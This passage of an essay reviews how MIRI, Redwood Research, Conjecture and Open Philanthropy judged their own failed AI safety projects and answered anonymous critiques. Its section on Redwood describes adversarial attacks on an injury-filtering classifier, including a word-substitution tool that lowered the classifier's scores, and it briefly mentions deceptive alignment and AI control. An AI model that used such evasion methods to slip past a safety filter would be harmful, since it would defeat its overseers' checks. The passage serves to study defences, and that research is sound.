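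An outsider could now assess the project only by its staff's reputation and earlier papers. MIRI had been more open about its other research. In *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018), MIRI researcher Scott Garrabrant forecast how much progress the institute would make that year in each of several areas, so that readers could later compare the forecasts with the results. For the 2017 work, Soares mentioned "long-term models of what sorts of short-term feats indicate progress" but did not say what the feats were.

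### Larger grants without a new review

Open Philanthropy still increased its support. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) explains a grant of $3.75 million over three years. The main new evidence was one outstanding machine learning researcher's very positive review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy's advisors were still skeptical on balance, but the foundation was now more confident that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". It also worried less that a large grant would look like an endorsement, because it had since made several other large grants in the field.

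The next write-up, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019), covers a grant of $2.65 million over two years and is only a few paragraphs long. Open Philanthropy saw the pros and cons much as before, and a committee set the amount by combining its members' judgements. Open Philanthropy gave almost the same explanation in 2020 for a $7.7 million grant, its largest to MIRI. The four grants total about $14.6 million.

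Neither of the last two write-ups contains a new assessment of the research, although in 2016 the foundation had said it would probably make a more thorough one after two years. The pros and cons it referred to came from reviews of Agent Foundations, but by 2020 the secret work had been MIRI's largest focus for several years. The committee's members may have known more than they published, but other donors had no way to tell. In April 2020, eight months before it announced the failure, MIRI said it expected the foundation to cover roughly 60% of its budget for 2020 and 2021 (MIRI, 2020).

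### What "largely failed" meant

Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief operating officer, wrote *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), but it includes a passage by Soares, who said the project had "largely failed, in the sense that neither Eliezer nor I have sufficient hope" to keep it as their main effort.

Soares reported that two people had lost confidence in the project, not that an experiment had gone wrong or a theorem had turned out to be false. He did not know whether to blame the way MIRI had carried out the project, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the theory. They had lost confidence partly because the work was moving too slowly, given how soon they thought human-level AI might arrive. By that standard, a sound idea can fail because other people's AI is improving quickly. Many people at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope for the underlying theory.

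MIRI's assessment changed fairly suddenly, at least publicly. In December 2019 it had reported "steady progress", along with disappointment at the concrete results. A year later Bourgon opened his update by calling 2020 "a year of experimentation and adjustment", and used the word "failed" only further down. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) summarized the news as "less concrete progress than we expected". A donor who read only that summary would have learned that MIRI was scaling the work back, but not that its research leaders thought the work had failed.

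Bourgon wrote that some staff were leaving because MIRI was moving away from work that suited them, while others would try to rescue the 2017 ideas or explore new ones. He gave no names or numbers. MIRI spent just over $7.4 million in 2020 and expected to spend between $6 million and $7.5 million in 2021. It held no formal fundraiser that winter because it wanted to wait until its plans were more solid. This was honorable, but it was also easier because MIRI had already raised more than $6 million that year, including $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy.

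Of the six questions, MIRI does best on whether behaviour changed, because its two leading researchers stopped concentrating on the project that had excited them most. MIRI also deserves credit for admitting that its secret project had failed, which outsiders could hardly have discovered.

MIRI does badly on the other four. It had stated a broad goal beforehand but no public milestones. Bourgon gave MIRI's total spending without saying how much of it, or how many researchers, had gone into the failed project. He did not estimate what the same people might have achieved elsewhere, and he cited no outside review of the results. He listed papers that MIRI had published that year on other subjects, including a theory of reasoning when the truth is not among the possibilities considered. But he warned that MIRI's public work was unrepresentative of its research, so these papers can't replace the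 missing evidence.

### Was it a reasonable bet?

MIRI's defenders can say that ambitious research usually fails, so one failure does not make the attempt foolish. If systems trained by gradient descent are as hard to align as MIRI believes, it made sense for someone to look for an alternative, and few others were trying. The *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity* (2018) described MIRI's specialty as mathematics that academics were unlikely to produce. On this view, MIRI managed the research well by stopping it after about three years.

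This is a good argument for some funding. But it could justify funding almost any unusual project forever unless the funder decides when a lack of results should count against it. Open Philanthropy did set such a date in 2016. The glowing review of logical induction arguably gave the funder the stronger case it had asked for, but only for the older mathematics.

Critics can point out that Karnofsky warned in 2012 that complex plans usually fail without feedback, and that MIRI chose to have less feedback six years later. Nobody can say whether outside criticism would have improved the project or ended it sooner, because even Soares could not identify why it failed. The secrecy also prevents other researchers from learning what MIRI tried, so some may repeat it. MIRI could reply that even abandoned ideas might help someone build dangerous AI. That reply is consistent with its policy, but outsiders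 can't test it, and MIRI could give it even if the ideas were worthless.

Bourgon wrote that MIRI's research leaders remained pessimistic about most other alignment proposals after their own research failed. They may have been right, since one approach can fail without making another more likely to work. But they had been too hopeful about their own project in 2018, which is a reason to give less weight to their rankings of different approaches.

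Supporters of the older mathematical work have also disagreed about its value. In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, Rice and Manheim (2022) called it one of the most controversial and ambitious approaches to AI safety and set out the competing arguments about whether it would help.

MIRI later described itself as a group that should drop any old belief or strategy that proved wrong, and by 2024 research was no longer its priority. In a comment under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), an employee speaking personally called the Agent Foundations team a "slam dunk" whose ideas had become basic to discussions of agency in AI. The employee also thought a research push in "2020/2021" had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. The dates don't match the project that began in 2017, so the employee may have meant a later one. Readers can check the claim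 about Agent Foundations by looking at who uses its published ideas, but they have to take the employee's word that the failed push was a good bet.

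## Redwood Research and Conjecture: self-reviews, anonymous critiques and replies

Redwood Research is a non-profit in Berkeley that took up technical safety research in 2021. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture, a London company that started work in March 2022 with five early employees. Both organizations studied language models similar to those companies were already selling, so outsiders could judge their results more easily than they could judge MIRI's secret work. In late 2022 each published a frank review of its own research. The following year, anonymous critics using the name Omega posted long assessments of both on the EA Forum. Readers can therefore compare each organization's account of its work with the outsiders' criticisms.

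### Redwood's injury classifier

Developers usually judge a model by its average performance, but Redwood worried about models that could cause a catastrophe with a single mistake, perhaps in a situation that ordinary testing never covers. One possible remedy is adversarial training, in which people search for inputs that make the model fail and developers train the model on those inputs. Paul Christiano, who sat on Redwood's board, proposed trying this on a harmless stand-in for catastrophe.

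Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, chose physical injuries in fiction. A language model that Redwood had tuned on fan fiction read three sentences of a story and proposed a fourth. A smaller model, the classifier, estimated the probability that the new sentence injured someone, and the system discarded any sentence that scored above a threshold. Contractors labelled about 166,000 passages to train the first version. Redwood then ran three rounds of attacks and retrained the classifier after each:

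1. Contractors wrote injurious passages by hand and submitted the ones that fooled the classifier. This added 1,492 passages to the training data.
2. GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, paraphrased the successful attacks, which added 12,514.
3. Contractors used a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and suggested replacements that would lower it. This added 4,904.

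Redwood could set the filter to discard any sentence with an estimated injury probability above roughly 0.2%. At that threshold it also rejected about a quarter of the harmless passages, but the story-writing model could generate another. Contractors preferred the filtered stories to unfiltered ones 49.4% of the time, so the strict threshold barely reduced quality.

The final classifier and the first version, which had received no adversarial training, each missed only two of the 2,447 injurious passages in a random sample of about 100,000. The strict threshold accounted for nearly all of this low miss rate, and it left too few errors to show whether the training had helped on ordinary text.

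The training made the classifier harder to fool deliberately. With the tool, contractors needed an average of 13 minutes to beat the first version and 26 to beat the last. Without it, they needed 20 and 44 minutes. Successful attacks also seemed to become milder. The worst one in a sample against the first version revealed that a character had lost his only remaining hand, while the worst against the last version implied that someone's father had died. The evidence for this is thin, since one researcher rated ten passages per version. Ziegler and colleagues admit that Redwood's own staff could still write attacks that described direct injuries.

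### How Redwood corrected itself

In its blog post announcing the paper, Redwood described the work as progress towards techniques that might substantially reduce the chance of "deceptive alignment", in which an AI system behaves well only until it can get away with behaving badly. A reader asked whether the work had succeeded, since an attack took only twice as long as before. One of the researchers replied that they had made real progress but had hoped for more, and guessed that the tool made attackers about ten times faster.

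The announcement also claimed that finding failures with the tool took about 1,000 times less effort than checking random outputs. Another reader pointed out that the comparison was unfair because contractors without the tool would also easily beat random checking. Redwood then compared attackers with and without the tool and added the results to the paper. The times above come from that experiment, and they imply that the tool made attackers 1.5 to 1.7 times faster.

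In September 2022 Daniel Ziegler, the paper's lead author, went much further in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (dmz, 2022). He wrote that Redwood had wanted a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injury, and that it "fell well short of that target". The training had not reduced the failure rate on random text or eliminated blatant failures. A colleague using the tool had taken about 40 minutes to write a passage in which a character's eyes exploded and he died instantly. The classifier gave the passage a 0.10% chance of containing an injury, low enough to pass even the strict filter. Ziegler regretted "giving a misleading impression of how much we accomplished", and Redwood put a correction at the top of the announcement.

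He blamed several choices. Redwood had told contractors to push the score as low as possible, so they wrote borderline passages and the classifier never trained on blatant ones. It had updated the classifier only once while collecting the last round of attacks, which let contractors reuse the same tricks. The classifier could also fail just by misunderstanding a sentence. A larger model would have made fewer such mistakes, but nobody would have learned much about controlling a system that understands what it is doing.

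Because of these flaws, dmz did not count the project as a proper negative result. He thought it showed that robustness would not come easily to a team that made many mistakes, but showed little about what a better-run project could do. His view is fair, but Redwood would presumably have counted a success in the method's favor, so readers have reason to be wary of a test that can only support it.

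Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who advised Redwood, later said that Redwood next tried the method on simpler tasks for several months, made less progress than it wanted and stopped. He thought it should have stopped after one or two months, and that it had lost time partly because it was unfamiliar with earlier research.

This is a better self-evaluation than FHI's or MIRI's. Ziegler compared the result with a goal Redwood had set beforehand and publicly described a specific failure. The admission carried some risk, because Redwood still needed grants and recruits. But he did not say what the project had cost, so readers can't tell whether its "value as a learning experience" was worth it.

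### Conjecture after eight months

Two months later, Conjecture published a retrospective on its first eight months. Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022) reviewed the work project by project and wrote that most of the company's efforts had "not made meaningful progress on the alignment problem".

- The interpretability team, which tried to work out what happens inside neural networks, had proposed analysing them in terms of regions called polytopes instead of single neurons, since one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The current practical usefulness of this idea was "negligible", and the team had spent too long polishing the paper.
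- A popular essay, *Simulators*, offered a new way of thinking about models like GPT. It took months, and experienced researchers did not find it helpful.
- Conjecture had written a binding policy for keeping dangerous findings secret and published it so that others would copy it. No other organization had publicly committed to anything similar.
- Senior staff had spent much more time than they expected on raising money. For a few months Conjecture had also over-optimized its research to be legible to funders, which slowed it down.

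The last admission is the most useful for judging these organizations, because in it the founders confirm that courting donors distorted the research.

The general admission was less damaging than it sounds. Leahy and colleagues judged themselves by whether they had solved the alignment problem, and almost every organization in the field would fail by that standard. They also had a new strategy to promote, which included faster research, more publication and a new product business, and they were advertising at least nine jobs. Still, they could have described *Simulators* as a hit and said no more about it.

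Readers responded warmly. Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, wrote that Conjecture was more competent and more focused on alignment than he had expected, but that selling products was possibly "the beginning of the end". Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, praised the candour and agreed that Conjecture had not yet done anything that addressed the core of the problem. Alex Flint was less sure about the new method. He said that progress in alignment had usually come from thinking about a problem for a long time, and asked how Conjecture chose the topics for its two-week research sprints.

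Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022) appeared a day later. In it, Adam Shimi reviewed an incubator he had run for independent researchers. Shimi thought that too few people were working on alignment, and in too few ways, so Refine was meant to help its five participants develop radically different research agendas. He concluded that it fell short of that goal, although most participants left with a better understanding of the field. He said he planned no further cohort in the foreseeable future.

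A later commenter on LessWrong, who had discussed Refine with Shimi, thought this was too harsh. The commenter argued that truly new directions are rare even when an organizer does everything right, and that most successes will be variations on existing approaches, but agreed that the programme had been too short. Still, Shimi had chosen the goal himself, and he deserves credit for not quietly replacing it with the easier goal of introducing people to the field.

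### Omega on Redwood

Omega posted the Redwood critique at the end of March 2023, after Redwood had read a draft and suggested corrections. It was the first in a series, *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, about organizations that received more than $10 million a year.

Omega's main charge was that Redwood had produced too little for its money. Redwood had received just over $21 million, $20 million of it from Open Philanthropy, and had placed two papers at conferences. Omega considered the better one no more impressive than two papers by independent researchers and PhD students, though it admitted that those two were among the best of their kind. Much of Redwood's research was unpublished. Some of Omega's reviewers had seen parts of it and thought it generally worse than the published work, but nobody else could check that assessment.

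Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, replied that $20 million was the wrong figure, because about a third of the money paid for Constellation, an office that Redwood ran for several safety organizations. Omega had mentioned this split but seems to have ignored it in an important comparison. Omega wrote that Redwood had 3.5 times the funding of CHAI, a research center at the University of California, Berkeley, without 3.5 times the output. If we count only the roughly $6.6 million a year that Redwood spent on itself, against CHAI's $3 million, the ratio is about 2.2. Redwood was still expensive, partly because it paid its staff two to three times what academic labs did.

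Thomas also wrote that most of Redwood's expected value came from futures in which it produced more research per dollar than it had so far. He came close to conceding the point about Redwood's past record, and moved the argument to whether Redwood would improve.

Omega next argued that Redwood's leaders had too little research experience. Redwood's most experienced machine learning researcher had spent four years at OpenAI, which Omega thought comparable to having just finished a PhD. Buck Shlegeris, the chief technology officer, had three years of software engineering experience and two years at MIRI. These career details were public, but how much they mattered was debatable. Steinhardt thought Shlegeris was stronger than most people with machine learning PhDs, though weaker at experiments. Omega replied that some contributors had changed their minds about him.

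In Omega's view, experienced researchers would have known the injury project was going to fail. Hundreds or thousands of people had spent almost a decade trying to protect image classifiers from attack, and the best defence on a standard benchmark still failed more than half the time against barely visible changes to a picture. Redwood had allowed its attackers to write anything, which is even harder to defend against.

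Steinhardt objected that one can tell such a story about any ambitious project after it fails, and said people had advised him against many of his most successful projects. He thought Redwood had chosen an interesting problem and then handled it badly, for example by pursuing two ambitious goals at once when it cared about only one. Omega agreed that the choice of problem was not the mistake and rewrote the passage, but still thought a better review of the literature could have saved time and money.

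Thomas defended the result itself. He agreed that earlier work on examples written to fool a model was the right comparison, but said the one Meta model of this kind that he had tried seemed much easier to fool than Redwood's. His test was informal and he had an interest in the outcome, but it suggests that Redwood had improved on the published state of the art, even though it fell far short of its own goal.

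The charges about working conditions were more serious and harder to check. Omega reported that Redwood had fired people with little warning, sometimes after a personal setback had made them less productive. Omega also said that burnout was common, that one job applicant's trial period had lasted four months, and that at least four people had left, considered leaving or turned down work because of the culture and the lack of diversity. According to Omega, more than ten people described pressure to conform at Constellation, and between five and ten felt that people in and around the office saw them more as potential romantic partners than as colleagues.

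All of this came from confidential conversations. Redwood privately told Omega that it disagreed with the claim that its leaders did not prioritise culture or diversity. But Omega had also heard that Redwood's leaders knew about the problem with dismissals, were changing who managed the research team, and intended to give staff two months' notice or feedback. If that is right, Redwood conceded the most concrete complaint by changing its behaviour.

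Omega's last criticism was of Redwood's ties to its main funder, Open Philanthropy. One of the foundation's chief executives sat on Redwood's board, another board member was married to an Open Philanthropy grantmaker, and two of Redwood's leaders were or had been in relationships with another grantmaker there. The foundation also rented space at Constellation for its staff. Omega did not show that any grant had resulted from these ties, and only suggested that they might have made unbiased evaluation harder. One commenter replied that funders often take board seats and that doing so is responsible. FTX's investors had been criticized for not taking them. This is a good defence of the board seat, but it doesn't address the marriage or the other relationships.

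The same commenter pointed out that Omega had forgotten a $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 when claiming that Open Philanthropy gave Redwood much more than any other non-profit lab. Omega corrected the claim and also removed an allegation about unwanted flirting after learning that it had not happened at Constellation. Omega said that the post had taken at least 50 hours to write, and that with more time they would have shown it to reviewers outside Redwood, who would have caught some of the mistakes.

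### Omega on Conjecture

The June 2023 critique of Conjecture was harsher. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* advised people to work almost anywhere else in AI safety and funders to withhold money until the company dealt with the authors' concerns. Conjecture had raised about $10 million, mostly from venture capitalists, and had grown from four people to at least 22. Omega thought that all of Conjecture's research together would not make an acceptable workshop paper, the least demanding kind of academic publication.

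Omega published Conjecture's reply in full. Conjecture called the draft "a hit piece, whether intentional or not" and declined to answer it line by line. The table lists the criticisms alongside the relevant parts of Conjecture's reply.

| Charge | Omega's evidence | Conjecture's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Weak research | Published posts, which Omega found unclear, overconfident and selective | Conceded, with a reminder that it had already admitted this; objected that Omega criticized outdated strategies |
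| Inexperienced leaders | Their public careers | None recorded; Omega added a section on this after the reply |
| Growth before good results | Staff numbers | No direct answer |
| Helping to speed up AI development | Leahy's role in EleutherAI, a group that released language models openly and supplied many early staff to the company Stability AI | Blamed OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic for the race |
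| An exaggerated claim in 2019 to have reproduced OpenAI's GPT-2 model | Leahy's own published correction | Complained that Omega was holding mistakes he had admitted against him |
| Misleading funders and governments | Accounts from unnamed people | Could not answer because Omega had obscured the details |
| Defensiveness towards critics | Accounts from unnamed people | Offered to debate anyone in public |
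| No safeguard against pressure from investors | The founders' control and the investors' stake | No direct answer |

The two sides largely agreed that the research was weak but gave different reasons. Conjecture thought it had spent too much effort making its work clear and polished, while Omega had found many of the posts difficult to understand. A commenter objected that it was unfair to judge Conjecture's findings as finished papers, because it was making risky bets and had labelled the findings as preliminary. Another asked how else funders were supposed to choose, since if output did not count, they would need other reasons to expect a breakthrough, such as the researchers' record. Omega conceded that they should have stated their doubts about that record from the start.

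The charge of dishonesty mattered most. One experienced safety researcher remembered Leahy saying that he told investors Conjecture was very interested in making products, when the company's main focus was safety. Omega had also heard that Conjecture presented itself to governments as having more standing among safety researchers than it did. Omega gave no dates, documents or names, because the sources had asked for confidentiality. Conjecture did not specifically deny either account, but this shouldn't count heavily against it, since it is hard to rebut an account of an unidentified meeting.

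Conjecture also accused its critics of a breach of confidence. It said that most of the critique drew on private discussions in August 2022 with FTX's charitable fund and about 15 people who helped distribute its money, and that either someone had leaked those discussions to the critics or one of the critics had taken part in them. Omega answered that more than 90% of the critique rested on public information and their own impressions, and that the reports of misrepresentation came from elsewhere. But they removed a reference to one conversation and some figures about planned growth, which suggests that Conjecture was right about at least those details.

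Omega also softened the tone of the section on Leahy and made it clearer that he had admitted his 2019 mistake. After further criticism, Omega revised their career advice to accept that Conjecture might be the best choice for a small number of people who believed in its plan and could work without much guidance.

A longer argument under the post was about how much evidence such advice requires. The commenter who had defended risky research first said that publicly telling people not to join a company was irresponsible without very strong proof. The reply was that nobody demands proof when someone publicly recommends an employer, so demanding it only for warnings would give job seekers an overly positive picture. The commenter largely conceded, and in the end objected mainly to Omega's wording.

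### What anonymity protected and concealed

Omega said that two technical safety researchers, one with more than four years' experience and one junior, wrote the Redwood critique. According to *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, a technical researcher with similar experience and a non-technical member of the effective altruism community wrote the Conjecture critique. Omega thought signing the critiques would be "professionally unwise", and warned readers not to assume that they were unbiased or had nothing to gain.

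The fear was reasonable, because Open Philanthropy's staff worked out of Redwood's office and a critic could offend a funder, a landlord and several possible employers with a single post. Anonymity also let current and former staff describe their treatment without risking a reference. Neither organization had said anything comparable about its working conditions in its own review, so readers would probably not have learned of these complaints otherwise.

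Omega's anonymity hardly matters for the public evidence, because anyone can look up a grant or read a paper, as the commenters who corrected Omega's figures did. It matters more for the confidential evidence. A journalist who quotes an unnamed source stakes their own name and reputation on that source, whereas Omega asked readers to trust unnamed people on the word of other unnamed people. The 90% figure is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because the most serious allegations were in the remaining 10%.

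Readers also could not check for conflicts of interest. The authors might have worked for a competitor, applied unsuccessfully for a job or received money from the same funder. A post called *Against Anonymous Hit Pieces* demanded that they disclose their funding and affiliations at once, and appealed to the right to face one's accuser. It accepted that anonymity can be useful for whistleblowing, but said that anonymous calls for an organization to stop hiring or lose its funding were "a very obvious vector for abuse". Full disclosure would probably have identified the authors because the field is so small. A trusted third party could have confirmed their affiliations and spoken to some of the sources without naming anyone, which would have answered much of the objection.

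The anonymous authors were themselves criticized. Omega described the days after one round of comments as "pretty tough" because some readers seemed to suspect the authors of trying to mislead people. Others wanted them to continue. In a reply to Omega in *Omega's Shortform*, a commenter called Oli disagreed strongly with both critiques but offered to help with future ones. Oli thought the evidence about Leahy's character was probably the most important part of the Conjecture post. After the collapse of FTX, Oli wanted more people to examine prominent figures and organizations.

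### Which criticisms aged well

Redwood's leaders have not tried to defend the injury project. Longterm Wiki's *Redwood Research*, a machine-compiled page and so a weak source, quotes Shlegeris, who later became chief executive, as saying that it "went kind of surprisingly badly". That matches what Ziegler wrote in 2022. Redwood has since focused on how developers can use powerful AI models safely even if the models are working against them.

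Omega was right that Redwood's early research was a poor return on a very large budget, and that the interpretability work it had expanded so quickly would not last. Omega had heard that Redwood planned to end that work within six months, even though it had just brought in 30 to 50 junior people to do it. But Omega also wrote that many successful organizations had changed direction at a similar size, and was "cautiously optimistic" about Redwood. That optimism has also held up, since by 2026 Redwood had enough standing to help review a serious security incident at OpenAI. Steinhardt therefore seems right to have warned that reviewers of a two-year-old research group can judge what it has wasted much better than what it has learned.

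It is harder to say whether Redwood needed more senior researchers. A more experienced team might have found a good direction sooner and with fewer layoffs, so Redwood's later change of direction doesn't show that Omega's advice was wrong. The complaints about working conditions are for current and former staff to judge, and outsiders still have no good way to tell whether the promised changes lasted.

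Conjecture's new plan, "cognitive emulation", was to build AI systems of limited ability that reason as people do, so that people can follow and control them. LessWrong's *Conjecture (org)* lists Leahy and Alfour's early 2023 proposal and a separate post of questions about it. Omega considered the plan extremely ambitious and complained that Conjecture was withholding the details under its secrecy policy. Commenters had asked for a concrete research path but had not received one.

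A former intern wrote a fuller account of the strategy in the summer of 2023 and published it about six months later, after staff had commented on a draft. The intern believed it still roughly described what Conjecture was doing. Since then the founders have become better known for public campaigning than for research, and Conjecture does not appear to have published a working system that shows the plan can succeed. In 2022 the founders said they were looking for results that would make people say "woah, that really works". Omega's scepticism has held up by that standard, though, as with MIRI, secrecy makes it hard to tell whether the plan failed or Conjecture never fully tried it.

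## Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, on its own grantmaking

FHI, MIRI and Redwood all depended heavily on Open Philanthropy, which began as a project inside GiveWell and became independent in 2017. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. Strictly speaking, Open Philanthropy recommends grants and the couple decide whether to make them. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 because it was working with more and more other donors. Besides AI, it funds malaria prevention, better conditions for farm animals and campaigns to build more housing. It directed more than $1 billion in total in 2025.

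Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, publishes a review of each year the following March. The most important admission in the reviews of 2023, 2024 and 2025 is that Open Philanthropy spent too little on technical safety research. Readers can compare the reviews to check whether an admission in one year changed anything by the next.

### The collapse of FTX

Berger (2024), in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, describes two turbulent years. Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund quickly became a major funder of work on AI risk and pandemics before FTX failed in late 2022. Its grantees had planned around money that never arrived or that they might have to return. Open Philanthropy invited them to apply for emergency grants. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher there, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organization with a podcast, that she had never made a grant before and then made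 50 in about six weeks.

Berger writes that Open Philanthropy never received donations from FTX. He adds that shortly before FTX collapsed, Holden Karnofsky, then his co-chief executive, had warned against the reckless, maximizing strand of effective altruism. These points make the organization sound more far-sighted than it was, because Berger admits later in the same review that it had "very wrongly" expected the Future Fund to give away tens of billions of dollars.

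The forecast mattered because Open Philanthropy uses expected funding to compare causes. Where it lacks clear data, it assumes that the benefit of spending grows with the logarithm of the total, so the value of an additional dollar is inversely proportional to total funding. The collapse cut its estimate of future funding for catastrophic risks by more than half, which by this formula more than doubled the value of an additional dollar.

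But its available assets had also fallen by about half during 2022, largely because Meta's share price dropped, and had since recovered only half the loss. Berger also wanted to avoid the "rashness and profligacy" of some funding in the FTX years. Open Philanthropy therefore raised the standard for grants to reduce catastrophic risks. It kept that standard while aiming to roughly double its spending on those risks over the next few years, if it could find enough good projects.

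Open Philanthropy helped the charity Effective Ventures buy Wytham Abbey, an event venue in Oxford, when FTX made money seem abundant. Berger does not give the price. Open Philanthropy later asked the charity to sell the venue. Berger regrets not objecting to the grant at the time, because critics came to see an "effective altruist castle" as a symbol of hypocrisy, which hurt people who had nothing to do with it. He does not much mind that the grant fell below the new standard, since a funder with no such grants was probably too cautious before the standard changed.

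Berger's admission that Open Philanthropy had hired too slowly turned out to matter more. Between 2019 and 2022, its grants against catastrophic risks grew more than sevenfold, but the number of staff making them only doubled. He planned to recruit more senior people.

### "Too slow"

In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) reported that Open Philanthropy had committed roughly $50 million to technical AI safety research in 2024. He thought that this "rate of spending was too slow" and that the organization was "now playing catchup".

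This was easier for Berger to admit than some other mistakes would have been. He was not confessing to waste, grant applicants would welcome the admission, and he was about to ask for more staff and larger budgets. Still, Open Philanthropy's main job is choosing where money does the most good, and he was saying that it had chosen wrongly on a subject it considered urgent.

He gives two reasons. The first is that Open Philanthropy had struggled to hire qualified senior people, and a search for an outsider with extensive technical experience had failed. The second is that it had been disappointed by what its earlier technical grants achieved, and had been slow to see that AI progress was changing the likely returns. Researchers can now test predictions about dangerous behaviour on real models and then test remedies, but they had far less to experiment on when models were much weaker. A type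 of grant that disappointed in 2019 could therefore have been a good one by 2023.

Berger does not say which grants had disappointed or how he judged them. He could have cited MIRI and Redwood, which had both published accounts of failed projects after receiving millions from Open Philanthropy. Without examples, readers can't tell whether the grants were badly chosen or simply made too early.

Cotra told 80,000 Hours that when she took charge of the technical grants in late 2023, everyone who had worked on them had left, some for FTX's foundation. She said that most decisions between 2015 and 2022 had relied on rules of thumb, such as whether the applicant was a good researcher who cared about safety. She wanted to work out how each line of research would help prevent AI systems from taking over, which takes much longer.

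Cotra's manager, Karnofsky, left at about the same time, and the remaining leaders knew less about AI. She wrote a memo in favor of her approach and hoped they would argue with it. They expressed some skepticism but told her she could go ahead. She felt alone, thought she was "not very good at hiring and management", and took four months' leave from September 2024. She still believed in her arguments, but said the attempt was "not a wild success".

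Her largest bet was $25 million for benchmarks that test how well AI agents carry out realistic, difficult tasks. She was fairly happy with the result, but granted that a sceptic could say she might have funded twice as much work across ten areas with less effort. Berger reports that the American and British governments, OpenAI and Anthropic already use some of the benchmarks. By his figures, the benchmarks took up about half of the year's technical safety money. Measuring what AI can do helps people prepare for it but does not in itself make any system safer, so spending on methods for making AI safe was even lower than the $50 million total suggests.

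By Cotra's account, a shortage of candidates was only part of the problem, and Open Philanthropy had also put someone new to grantmaking in charge of a programme it considered vital, then given her little attention. Berger writes only that she decided to focus more on tracking AI capabilities. He may have been protecting an employee's privacy, but he could have described the leaders' role without discussing hers. He also does not consider whether the higher standard adopted after FTX slowed the spending.

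Berger had written a better post-mortem a year earlier, about lead poisoning, with a chronology of delays that the 2024 review lacks for AI safety. Open Philanthropy had considered working on lead since 2019, and a report it commissioned came out in 2021, but it did not start in earnest for another two and a half years. Berger identified three occasions when it could have moved sooner. First it assumed that GiveWell had the subject covered, then it spent nine months on further research, and finally it postponed hiring until it had settled its budgets. He thought each decision seemed reasonable on its own but that together they caused "a painfully long delay".

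### Information security and the backlash

Berger also admitted in the 2024 review that Open Philanthropy had been slow to fund work to prevent the theft of the files that make up an advanced AI model. It had recognized the risk early, but for years nobody on its staff clearly had the job of funding this work. By March 2025 it had made some grants and planned to do more.

Berger was less definite about politics. Governments had shown less interest in AI safety rules in 2024 than in 2023, and an organized lobby had formed to oppose such rules. He had not predicted how strong the opposition would be. He thought some of it was easy to explain, since AI had become very valuable and had not yet caused large public harms. But he wondered whether safety advocates had made "avoidable oversteps", and said the first version of SB 1047, a California bill, seemed to have mobilized some thoughtful opponents.

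Berger left the question open and asked it about the movement as a whole. Open Philanthropy was the movement's largest funder, and a year earlier he had been glad to say that its grantees contributed to the British AI Safety Summit and an American executive order. If it shares the credit for such successes, it should also ask which of its grants contributed to the backlash. Berger did not return to this question, or to information security, in his March 2026 letter.

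### Spending more than tripled

Open Philanthropy acted on the admission about technical safety. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), its technical safety grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants. Early in 2025 it published a detailed request for proposals, through which it expected to award at least $40 million. It also changed its approval process so that staff could decide faster.

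Berger first gave the 2024 figure as roughly $50 million and later as $46 million, without explaining the difference. He may have rounded up the first time, or he may have counted slightly different things, since the earlier figure is for money "committed" to research projects and the later one is for the technical team's "total giving". Spending grew about 3.4 times from the lower figure and 3.1 times from the higher, so the choice makes little difference.

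Berger warned that AI grants might not rise dramatically again in 2026. His staff had limited time, and he thought that helping to found new organizations could achieve more than enlarging existing grants, though it would be slower at first. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to start ambitious AI safety projects, fits that plan.

The 2026 letter also helps explain the earlier delay. Berger had worked mostly on global health and American policy, and at first doubted that AI risk was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. He began each of the last few years half expecting AI progress to slow down. He now admits that people who expected human-level AI soon have predicted "much more accurate[ly]" than he did. This admission is more personal and more useful than the one about spending, because it suggests that the person in charge of the budget was slow to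 believe the case for enlarging it. He sensibly adds that extrapolating from recent trends is also how bubbles form.

The concession is hard to reconcile with the 2024 review, in which Berger called Karnofsky's 2016 forecast "very prescient". Karnofsky had given at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. That was bold in 2016, but the period runs until 2036, and such a low probability is compatible with almost any outcome. If the people with shorter timelines are right, it was too low. Karnofsky deserves credit for taking the possibility seriously when few funders did. Cotra, who had led much of the organization's own forecasting, left in 2025, as did two other senior AI researchers. Berger says he may need to rebuild the team.

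### What the money achieved

The tripled budget shows that Coefficient Giving corrected its own behaviour, but not that the research it funded was any good. Berger acknowledged this in March 2025, when he wrote that it "remains to be seen" how the expansion would turn out. A year later it was still too early to judge most of the new grants, but not the older ones, some of which are now ten years old.

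Berger's list of the organization's biggest successes includes numbers for most causes. He writes that its global health grants have saved more than 100,000 lives and that its farm animal work has improved the lives of more than 3 billion animals. For AI, he writes that "we jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security" and that its grantees went on to do "field-defining work". He gives no number for AI, and there may be no sensible one. But he could have named a few results and explained what probably would have happened without the grants.

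MIRI and FHI had already been working on AI safety for years when Open Philanthropy began funding it in 2015, so "jumpstarted" is too strong if it means that Open Philanthropy started the field. Berger and Oehlsen claim more modestly, in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, that few philanthropists were involved at the time. "Jumpstarted" is easier to defend if it refers to the field's growth. Open Philanthropy paid for training programmes and new research centres when hardly anyone else would, and the field needed these before it could employ many people.

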